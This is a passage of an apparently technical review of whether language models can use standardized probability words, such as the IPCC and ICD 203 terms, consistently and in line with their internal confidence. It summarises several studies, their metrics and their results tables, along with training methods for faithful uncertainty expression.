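Without a prescribed vocabulary, GPT-5.5 had an error of 4.5, so its phrases preserved about as much information as the official American list would. But GPT-5.5 also interpreted the phrases in this test, and a human reader wouldn't know what probabilities it uses them for. For a model this good, a lexicon would add little precision, but it would tell readers what the words mean.

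A lexicon would also stop the model from switching between near-synonyms. In five attempts at the same number, GPT-5.5 used about 1.4 different phrases on average. GPT-5.4 had a slightly larger round-trip error but almost always repeated the same phrase, so a developer who cares about consistency might prefer it.

### Choosing from a closed list

Tang and colleagues tested how GPT-4 chooses from a supplied list of probability phrases, as it would have to do with a standardized vocabulary. They gave it 20 invented measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one. The longer version of the list had five phrases, ranging from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not". In one question, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, which suggests a 60% chance that the next one would be too. The correct phrase was "is maybe" according to the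 researchers' scoring ranges, which they had not shown GPT-4.

GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four measures but fell well short of a perfect score on most. It came close to perfect on the measure of whether its phrases grew stronger as the probability rose, but largely because it gave the same phrase at every probability, which that measure didn't count as a mistake. Asking GPT-4 to calculate the probability before answering helped it pick the correct phrase more often but didn't significantly improve its other scores.

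Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (July 2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran a much larger test with the IPCC's seven main terms. Each question described a forecasting system that had produced 100 slightly different estimates of the same probability. For example, a question might list estimates of 0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on for the chance of a catastrophic flood next year. The model had to choose an IPCC term for how likely the flood was, and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for how certain the forecast itself was.

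The estimates came from a beta distribution, a curve that describes values between 0 and 1. The researchers set the position of its peak, *m*, and a number *n* that controls how tightly the estimates cluster around the peak. In the usual notation, the curve's two parameters are

α = *m*(*n* − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − *m*)(*n* − 2) + 1.

They used ten values of *m* from 0.05 to 0.95 and ten of *n* from 50 to 950, which gave 100 simulated forecasts. They set *m* and *n* themselves, so they knew which forecasts warranted the stronger words.

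They calculated two scores. For the consistency score, they asked the same question ten times, compared every answer with every other, and took the share of pairs in which the two words were the same. If the model answers "likely" nine times and "very likely" once, 36 of the 45 pairs match and the score is 0.8.

The other score measures whether stronger words go with higher probabilities. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call it calibration, but it doesn't compare the words with how often events happen, so "ordering score" is a clearer name. It takes every pair of forecasts that received different words and awards 1 if the forecast with the stronger word had the higher value, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The average, *A*, is then reduced if the model used only some of the seven words:

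ordering score = *A* × log(*v*) / log(7),

where *v* is the number of words it used. The reduction prevents a model from scoring well as GPT-4 did, by repeating itself. A model that used a single word would get 0. One that used only "unlikely" and "likely", always in the right order, would get 0.36. Picking from all seven words at random would earn about 0.5, so a score below 0.5 usually means that the model used few words, not that it put them in the wrong order.

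| Model | IPCC terms: consistency | IPCC terms: ordering | Uncertainty phrases: consistency | Uncertainty phrases: ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
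| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 did clearly better than the other models with the IPCC's terms. It gave the same answer every time and consistently chose terms for higher likelihood as the probability rose. DeepSeek-R1 7B was nearly as consistent, but its ordering score shows that it hardly varied its terms when the probability changed. Consistency is therefore useful only if the model also orders the terms well.

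### Subject, temperature and supplied statistics

People take the same probability word to mean a higher or lower probability depending on the event, and a lexicon is supposed to keep writers from varying their usage in the same way. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore put their forecasts into six contexts: floods, cancer, severe allergic reactions to a drug, gambling, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights. The context changed the smaller models' scores, but neither high stakes nor the number of people affected consistently raised or lowered them. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the context with a simple rule.

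GPT-5.4's choices barely depended on the context, so it apparently treated a 25% chance of cancer much like a 25% chance of seeing the northern lights. This is the right behaviour for a lexicon. The four older chatbots in Jackson and colleagues' study, by contrast, interpreted medical terms differently depending on the severity of the condition. But the tasks differed, since those chatbots had to interpret a word and GPT-5.4 was given numbers.

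Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.9. At higher temperatures, most models became much less consistent but got slightly better ordering scores. Their ordering scores improved because higher temperatures make unusual words more frequent, and the score increases when a model uses more of the list. So a developer who wanted to enforce a lexicon on a small model would set the temperature low and accept a narrower vocabulary. GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same at every temperature.

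The researchers also stated *m* and *n* directly in the prompt, so that the models didn't have to extract a probability from 100 numbers. This did not improve any model's score, though it made the scores vary less between contexts. Several small models did slightly worse, and GPT-5.4 did exactly as well as before. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in turning numbers into words, not in working out the numbers. That is a reasonable conclusion for the small models, and it means that a developer can't fix a small model's wording just by giving it a better probability estimate.

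### What the ordering score misses

A model can put probability words in the right order but set every boundary between them in the wrong place. For example, it might call a 55% chance "likely", a 65% chance "very likely" and any chance of 75% or more "virtually certain". These words get stronger as the probability rises, but the IPCC reserves "virtually certain" for probabilities of 99% or more.

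The ordering score penalises a model for following the IPCC's table. The simulated forecasts peaked at values from 5% to 95%, so none was extreme enough for "virtually certain" (at least 99%) or "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%). A model that followed the definitions would therefore use only five of the seven terms, and its score could not exceed log(5)/log(7), or 0.83. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.96, so in most runs it must have used at least one of the two extreme terms for a forecast that did not qualify.

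The published example prompt lists the IPCC's seven terms but not their ranges, so GPT-5.4 was not disobeying instructions when it spread the terms over the whole scale. That is a sensible way to use words without definitions. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can put the terms in order. It doesn't show whether the model would keep to the published ranges.

To address part of this problem, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also measured how far each answer's forecast was from the middle of the word's reference range. They took the ranges from the IPCC and an earlier paper on risk communication. The average distance was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and between 24 and 41 points for seven of the other eight models. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the events were, although GPT-5.4 did so by an average of only 1 point.

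Even perfect use of the IPCC's table would not reduce this distance to zero. For example, a forecast of 65% is "about as likely as not", but the middle of that term's range is 49.5%, which is 15.5 points away. Using the narrowest correct term for each of the ten peak values would give an average distance of about 6 points. GPT-5.4's distance of 8 points is close to that, so it has a good sense of the IPCC's terms over most of the scale without being taught them. The other models were so far off that some of their words must have been seriously misleading.

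GPT-5.4's remaining errors are likely to matter most at the ends of the scale. If it calls a 95% forecast "virtually certain", a reader who knows the IPCC's definition will assume at most a 1% chance that the event won't happen, when the real chance is 5%. This mistake adds little to an average error over the whole scale, because 95% is less than 5 points from the middle of the "virtually certain" range.

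### Words for uncertainty about a forecast

Even GPT-5.4 did poorly with the phrases from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", with an ordering score of 0.37. Like the other models, it kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", no matter how widely the estimates were spread. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues take this as a sign that even the largest models lack reliable wording for this kind of uncertainty.

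The task's design may have contributed to the low scores. When a forecast peaked at 55%, the standard deviation of the 100 estimates ranged from 1.6 points to about 7. A person who saw the most scattered estimates, which were mostly between 41% and 69%, might well call the forecast "somewhat certain" and would be unlikely to call it "completely uncertain". But a model could earn a full score only by using all seven phrases. It also saw one forecast at a time, so it couldn't know that a standard deviation of 7 points was the widest in the experiment. And because the phrases weren't defined, there was no cutoff above which estimates were too scattered to be called "somewhat certain".

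The score also compared the phrases with *n*, which does not exactly match the visible spread of the estimates. With *n* at 50, estimates that peak at 5% have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, half that of estimates that peak at 55%. A model that called the first forecast more certain would describe the numbers accurately, but the score counted both as equally uncertain. When the researchers used the variance of the estimates instead of *n*, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's to 0.54, both still far below GPT-5.4's 0.96 for the IPCC's terms.

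The experiment varied only the spread of a set of numbers, not the quality of the evidence, so it bears only indirectly on the evidence ratings that official bodies use alongside their probability words. The result does suggest that an assistant with a second scale would need definitions for that scale too, because the models did not agree on where one phrase should end and the next begin.

### Which results apply only to small models

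*Consistent but Miscalibrated* is an accurate title for most of the models in the study, but six of the nine are small, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) or fewer. The leading assistants have far more. For the IPCC's terms, the title doesn't fit GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the study. The other serious failures also occurred in small models, including all four that did worse in the round-trip test than they would have by always answering 50.

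Comparisons within model families also suggest that larger models do better. The round-trip error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Google's Gemma 4 had an error of 7.6 points with 26 billion parameters and 20.7 with eight billion. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Claude Opus 4.5, and Qwen3 4B ordered the IPCC's terms better than several models nearly twice its size. Companies often use small models to save money or to run an assistant on a phone, and they couldn't assume that a lexicon tested on a large model would work on a smaller one from the same family.

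Model size does not fully explain these errors. Most of the 19 models gave words higher probabilities than people do, and GPT-5.4 had trouble with the uncertainty phrases, so a large model can have the same weakness as small ones. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Gemini's own beliefs also influenced how they interpreted a speaker's words, but the models they tested were from 2024. Petridis and colleagues deliberately left out speakers and statements, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models still have this problem.

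The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Given the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it would be surprising if their successors could not match a number to a suitable word. A more useful test would give a current model a complete table, such as ICD 203, and probabilities close to its boundaries. A model that follows the table should call 79% "likely" and 81% "very likely", even if it would call both "very likely" in everyday English.

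Such a test should also use answers of normal length. In the tests that asked models to find a word for a known probability, the models picked a single word or short phrase for each question. Jackson and colleagues let chatbots answer patients' questions freely, but they measured the answers' length and readability and whether they contained a number, not whether the chatbots used probability words correctly. An assistant with a lexicon would have to use its words correctly throughout an explanation of several paragraphs, without adding an undefined "probably" or weakening a defined "very likely" with "perhaps". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that real chatbots mostly write long answers, which their method did not cover.

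## Can a model's words be tied to its own confidence?

For short answers, developers can train a model to choose words that roughly match its internal confidence. Without this training, even large models do it poorly. In the experiments on supplied probabilities, the researchers gave the model a number to put into words. When an assistant answers a real question, that number has to come from the model itself, and different ways of estimating it can give very different results.

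### Four estimates of internal confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. This probability depends on phrasing as well as content. If a model is 100% confident that Woody Allen directed a film but is equally likely to write "Woody Allen directed it" or "The director was Woody Allen", each sentence has a probability of only 50%.

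Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem because a second model compares what the answers mean. The method also works when a company gives outsiders access only to the text a model produces, as many do.

Self-report means asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes a refinement in which the model lists several possible answers, adds "none of the above", and divides 100% probability among them. The model therefore has to generate alternatives before it assigns a high probability, such as 95%, to its first answer.

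A probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model while the model works. Developers can train a probe to predict whether the model's answer will be right, but they need access to those numbers and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

The four estimates can disagree even when each works as intended, because they measure different things. As an illustration, suppose a model says that a certain bridge opened in 1932:

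| Estimate | Result | Possible reason | Word in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact sentence | 30% | The model could have phrased it in several ways | unlikely |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 70% | Three answers in ten give another year | likely |
| Self-report | 97% | The model has learned to sound sure | almost certain |
| Probe | 50% | The model often gets such dates wrong | roughly even chance |

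Publishing only the bands would therefore leave the definition incomplete, because users would also need to know which estimate the developer had used.

Some methods measure uncertainty about a question as a whole, but a lexicon needs a figure for each particular claim. If ten answers to a question split four, three and three, the most common one has 40% support. It has the same support if the other six answers all differ from one another, but a measure of overall spread would treat the second case as more uncertain.

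The *Systematic Evaluation* compared 24 methods that use only a model's text, on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best on all of them, but combinations of several signals did well under most conditions.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which DeepSeek-V3.1's wording didn't match its repeated answers. Asked five times how to bring on a sneeze, the model always recommended looking into sunlight, which was the correct option. When the prompt also told it to express uncertainty, it gave the same advice but said it was "not completely confident". On a medical exam question, its five answers named three different causes. With the uncertainty prompt, it said it was "fairly confident" of a cause that only one of the five answers had named and that wasn't among the options. The added instruction may have changed the model's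 answers as well as its wording, so these examples are only suggestive.

### Scoring the match

The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues is one minus the average gap between the certainty that the wording conveys and the model's internal confidence. Suppose four of ten samples support an answer, so its internal confidence is 0.40. In the word list of Eikema and colleagues, "certain" covers 0.90 to 1.00 and "possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55. Taking the middle of each band gives

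"certain": 1 − |0.95 − 0.40| = 0.45

"possible": 1 − |0.475 − 0.40| = 0.925.

Strictly, "possible" is the wrong word here. Its band starts just above 0.40, and exactly 0.40 belongs to "somewhat doubtful", which would score 0.95. The score heavily penalises "certain" but hardly distinguishes between neighbouring words, so a high score doesn't show that a model keeps to a lexicon's boundaries.

Researchers don't usually take the middle of a word's probability band as the confidence it expresses. Eikema and colleagues instead had GPT-5 judge how decisive each answer sounded. On 100 answers that the team had also labelled, GPT-5's judgements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the team's labels.

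To score a whole set of questions, Eikema and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by internal confidence, averaged the scores within each group, and averaged the ten results. This prevents a model whose samples nearly always agree from scoring well by calling everything "certain". Such a model instead scores about 0.5, which they describe as the result when wording is unrelated to confidence.

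But a model can do much better than 0.5 without knowing anything about its own confidence. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the wording always conveys the same certainty *d*, the average score is

1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2.

For *d* = 1 this is 0.5, but for *d* = 0.5 it is 0.75. An assistant that called every claim "possible" would score about 0.75 without telling its users anything useful, so 0.75 is a better benchmark than 0.5 for the results below.

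### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues based their nine bands on a review of how people interpret probability words. They later replaced all nine words to see whether the wording mattered.

| Internal confidence | Main list | Alternative list |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.10 | impossible | highly improbable |
| 0.10–0.20 | almost impossible | improbable |
| 0.20–0.30 | unlikely | doubtful |
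| 0.30–0.40 | somewhat doubtful | uncertain |
| 0.40–0.55 | possible | maybe |
| 0.55–0.70 | likely | reasonably possible |
| 0.70–0.80 | quite likely | good chance |
| 0.80–0.90 | very likely | highly probable |
| 0.90–1.00 | certain | definite |

The training data came from 5,654 questions in PopQA, a collection of questions such as who directed a film or where somebody was born. The model gave ten answers to each question, and each answer became a training example with its own hedge.

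Suppose seven of ten answers name Woody Allen and three name another director. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, which gives a confidence of 0.67 and the word "likely". Each of the three agrees with two of the other nine, which gives 0.22 and "unlikely". The training data then contain seven sentences saying that Allen was likely the director and three saying that the other person was unlikely to be the director. Because each name appears as often as it did in the original answers, the model should learn to add hedges without changing its answers.

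On a single processor, generating the data took 15 hours and training a model took about two and a half. The table shows results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on PopQA and two other sets of factual questions.

| Version of the model | Faithfulness: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
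| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge woven into the sentence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge added at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Training raised faithfulness on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, far more than a request in the prompt did. The gain carried over almost fully to the other two datasets. Results varied between models. Tülu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1, reached 0.71 with hedges woven into the answer but only 0.59 with hedges at the end, which was no better than prompting.

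Working hedges into the answers lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points compared with the original model, and by 3.0 to 6.6 points compared with the same model asked to express uncertainty. The accuracy measure was also lenient, because any answer that contained the correct name counted as correct. Even a statement that the right person "almost certainly" did not direct the film would have counted.

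This was a real possibility on PopQA, where the trained model described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". In one example, different samples named different directors for the film *Two of Us*, and one said it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had directed it. Someone who asked who directed the film would get a firm denial about a person they had never mentioned. Low agreement between samples usually means that the model doesn't know the answer, not that it has evidence against the name it chose. An assistant using this method would need to say "I don't know" at the bottom of the scale.

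Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gave its confidence as a number. It had the highest faithfulness on all three sets, with 0.81 on PopQA, even though none of its PopQA estimates was above 0.80. The benchmark of 0.75 makes this unsurprising, since cautious guesses near the middle score well. Such a model couldn't show users which answers need no checking. The version that wove hedges into its answers used the whole list, so its words conveyed more than its small lead over "always possible" suggests.

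With the alternative words, the model scored 0.80 instead of 0.78. A developer could therefore probably choose words that are clearer to readers without making them harder for the model to learn. The scores don't show whether readers would understand both lists equally well, because the researchers gave the GPT-5 judge examples that matched whichever list they were testing. The model also scored 0.80 when its training data switched between the two lists at random. The faithfulness score doesn't reward using the same word each time, so a developer would have to test consistency separately.

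### Learning what a model's own words are worth

A developer could instead leave a model's wording unchanged and work out what its phrases mean, much as people learn how seriously to take a friend's "probably". Duan and colleagues do this with a method called VOCAL. They prompt a model to answer questions with expressions of uncertainty, record which phrases it uses, and check whether its answers are right.

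VOCAL then assigns each phrase a value between 0 and 1. If an answer contains several phrases, its confidence *c* is the average of their values. The program chooses the values that minimise the total of

−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*),

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a phrase that always appears alone, the best value is simply the share of its answers that were right, so 8 out of 10 gives 0.8. Because some phrases are rare, VOCAL also pulls the values of similar-looking phrases together. If it compares their letters, this has the odd effect of pulling "likely" towards "unlikely".

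Duan and colleagues tested how well the values separate right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a random right answer has a higher value than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, values taken from human readers scored 0.41, worse than guessing, while those from VOCAL scored about 0.6. On school science questions, VOCAL scored 0.70. VOCAL needs only one answer to each question and did about as well as methods that need several, but it still often ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

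Some of the values for GPT-4o on the science questions look alarming:

| Phrase | Value learned for GPT-4o | Value for human readers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The values for GPT-4o's phrases don't justify precise conclusions about how often it was right, because Duan and colleagues probably ranked or rescaled them. All 23 values in the full list are multiples of 1/31, and all the values for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the same questions are multiples of 1/25. Success rates for phrases that occur different numbers of times would not share a denominator like this. Taken literally, the values would mean that GPT-4o was right more often when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "almost certain", and always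 wrong when it wrote "likely". But "I think" and "almost certain" are only one step apart on this scale.

"Very likely" shares its value of 0.355 with seven other entries, including "because" and "can", which suggests that the program learned little about any of them. The training data also came from only 300 questions per dataset, so the value for "likely" could depend on a few wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for the general finding that people's usual readings of these phrases are a poor guide to GPT-4o's accuracy.

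### Does a word keep its value on other subjects?

A user who has learned how reliable a model's "I think" is on one subject will tend to assume the same for others. Duan and colleagues tested whether values learned from one model worked for another and found they partly did, with scores of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions. They didn't test values from one subject on another, but three phrases appear in both their medical and science lists for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

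| Phrase | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| pretty sure | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| I think | 0.908 | 0.720 |
| not completely confident | 0.003 | 0.760 |

If these values are roughly right, "not completely confident" was a strong warning on medical questions and a fairly good sign on science questions. But the doubts about GPT-4o's values apply here too. The medical list also gives "likely" 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008, which looks like the result of too few examples.

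Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested on a much larger scale whether a phrase corresponds to the same internal confidence, rather than the same accuracy, across subjects. They measured internal confidence by the agreement among a model's repeated answers. For each of 13 models and 11 datasets, they averaged the model's confidence in sentences containing a given phrase, then used that average to predict its confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

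| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets | Agreement on the order of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The last column is a correlation, where 1 means that the phrases ranked in the same order on every dataset. GPT-5 used its phrases fairly predictably within a dataset, but the error more than doubled when Liu and Cohan applied the averages to other datasets. An average error of 26 points is larger than the width of ICD 203's "likely" band.

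Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases hardly differed in the confidence they stood for. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their values was only 8% of their average. If the average were 0.80, most phrases would lie within about 0.06 of it. One can predict such a model's confidence well without looking at its words, so Gemini's smaller error doesn't mean that it used words more precisely.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently, but much of this came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smallest models didn't all follow this pattern, and Qwen3 1.7B's correlation stayed the same. For the other models, whether a sentence was hedged was more informative than which hedge it used.

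The phrases also tended to stand for higher confidence on datasets where the model answered more questions correctly. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.63. Its "probably" therefore stood for lower confidence on hard subjects, where users most need to know what it means. Telling models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence didn't help. In the four models tested this way, the confidence levels that different phrases stood for moved even closer together.

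A published dictionary of a model's natural hedges would therefore be unreliable on subjects where the developer hadn't tested it. A fixed lexicon avoids this problem if software estimates the confidence first and then looks up the word.

### Confidence scores first, wording second

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to put a confidence score from 0 to 1 after every sentence. Another model then rewrites the answer so that its wording matches the scores.

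The first stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the better ones. The model answered each question 32 times. If a sentence's score is *s* and its internal confidence, estimated from agreement among the answers, is *g*, the reward for faithfulness is

1 − (*s* − *g*)²,

averaged over the sentences. A score of 0.9 for a sentence with 0.7 agreement earns 0.96, and a score of 0.2 earns 0.75. This reward had a weight of 12. Right answers had a weight of 1, as did scores that matched whether the answer was right. Two rewards for correct formatting had a weight of 3 each.

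Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and the method adds a simple form of it. The model predicts what share of its scores are faithful, and the researchers compare this with the actual share that lie within 0.10 of the internal confidence. They calculate

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

and multiply the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + *Z*, but only for answers that are more faithful than average. If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share is 0.5, *Z* is 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. Training thus favours answers that are faithful and that the model also recognises as faithful.

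Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including medical, scientific and mathematical questions. They compared their method with a special prompt and with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which they applied to the same two models.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
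| Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Special prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, scores | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback, scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Converting scores to words lost almost nothing. Metacognitive feedback mattered most for Qwen3, where ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than no training. The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" comes from this comparison, and the gain for Llama was about 9%. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reduced Qwen3's accuracy by 17 percentage points, far more than in the original experiments, so the drop in accuracy depends on the model.

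Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which scored 0.61, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70. Both received the special prompt but no training, and the researchers turned off or minimized their extended reasoning. The two small trained models were more faithful but knew less than the large ones; Gemini, for example, answered 78% of the questions correctly. Both large models scored below 0.75, so if their internal confidence covered the whole range, they would have done better by calling everything "possible". OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

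Even a score of 0.83 leaves an average gap of 17 points between a model's wording and its internal confidence. If the model's internal confidence in a claim is 67.5%, the middle of ICD 203's range for "likely", wording that overstates it by 17 points makes it sound like 84.5%, which is "very likely".

These figures aren't comparable with the 0.78 that Eikema and colleagues report, because Liu and colleagues revised the metric. The older version divides internal confidence into ten equal ranges and counts an empty range as 0.5. Suppose a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1.0, and its wording always matches that confidence. Four ranges score 1.0 and six are empty, so the older metric gives (4 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.70. The revised metric covers only the confidence levels that occur, so it gives 1.0.

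Liu and colleagues call the two versions of the metric "directly comparable", but the same answers received different scores. GPT-5 scored 0.51 on the older metric and 0.61 on the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.54 to 0.70, overtaking Gemini 3 Flash, which rose from 0.59 to 0.66. The new method also leads on the older metric, where its worded answers scored 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

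In the second stage, the rewriting model chooses from several hedges for each score and avoids repeating itself. Human judges preferred this style to the uniform hedges of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. A standardized vocabulary instead needs one word for each confidence band. Since the wording is a separate step, a developer could replace the varied hedges with a fixed table without repeating the expensive training.

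### Faithful but false

A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample has an internal confidence of 1.0, so it gets a faithfulness score of 0.95 for calling that answer "certain". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

For a group of similar answers, let *D* be the certainty that the wording conveys, *C* the internal confidence and *A* the share of answers that are right. Then

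|*D* − *A*| ≤ |*D* − *C*| + |*C* − *A*|.

The left side is the error that matters to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. Training for faithfulness reduces the first term on the right but doesn't change the second, so even perfectly faithful wording is as far from *A* as *C* is.

A developer can reduce the second term by checking how often the model's answers are right. If only 82% of the answers on which all ten samples agree are right, the software can translate full agreement into "very likely" instead of "certain". Duan and colleagues applied this kind of correction to VOCAL's estimates for GPT-4o. It cut the average gap between estimated confidence and accuracy from about 13 points to about 3 on three sets of mathematical and medical questions. They fitted and tested the correction on different questions from the same sets, so it might work less well on new subjects.

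Correcting the words in this way can lower the faithfulness score. In the example of full agreement, "certain" scores 0.95 and "very likely" scores 0.85, although "very likely" better describes how often such answers are right. Eikema and colleagues accept this conflict and leave accuracy to other kinds of training. Their method needs no marked answers, but when marked answers exist, the corrected figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to check a claim.

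### Long answers and new versions

All this evidence comes from fairly short answers. At least 98% of the answers that Eikema and colleagues used for training made a single claim. Liu and Cohan allowed one hedge per sentence and left longer texts to future work. Liu and colleagues included some reasoning tasks, but they gave each sentence one score and generally capped answers at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A sentence that gives a scientist's birthplace, year of birth and prizes makes several claims, which may need different uncertainty words.

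Longer answers also make agreement harder to define, because repeated answers may leave a claim out. Suppose an assistant's page about a town mentions a 1911 flood, and none of 20 other versions does. Eikema and colleagues count only contradictions, so the claim's confidence is 1.0, or "certain". Liu and colleagues count half a contradiction when the judge finds that a comparison doesn't apply. If that happened in all 20 cases, the confidence would be 0.5, or "possible", but neither figure is much evidence of whether there was a flood.

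Updates cause a different problem, because both training methods tie the words to one model's internal confidence. Suppose a model's samples agreed 60% of the time on a question, and it learned to hedge its answer with "likely". If its successor always gives the correct answer, "likely" is no longer faithful, and a developer who reused the old training data would teach the successor the wrong word. The researchers did not test their models after a later update. Repeating Faithful Uncertainty Tuning takes less than a day for a small model, but the largest assistants would need much more computing power.

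An assistant could avoid retraining by checking how well each reply agrees with other replies it generates to the same question. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 to have GPT-5 evaluate roughly 1,000 short answers against 20 samples each, or about 2.5 cents per answer. At that rate, checking a reply with thirty claims would cost about 75 cents, plus the cost of generating the 20 extra replies. A cheaper judge model could reduce the cost of checking, but the assistant would still have to generate the extra replies.

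## How do users respond to worded uncertainty, and what could an assistant use instead?

When an AI assistant sounds less sure of an answer, users trust the answer less and are more likely to check it. This leads them to a better answer mainly when they have a way to check. The experiments that show this used ordinary hedges, so they don't show whether a standardized vocabulary would work better than free wording.

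### What users think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in them. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

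In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' normal explanations. In the second, 179 read versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Every question appeared with all three phrases, but to different people, so the researchers could simulate an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the estimates from people who saw the matching phrase.

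In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better. Discrimination, which Duan and colleagues also measured, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Users, normal wording | Users, matched wording | Discrimination: model | Users, normal wording | Users, matched wording |
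|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

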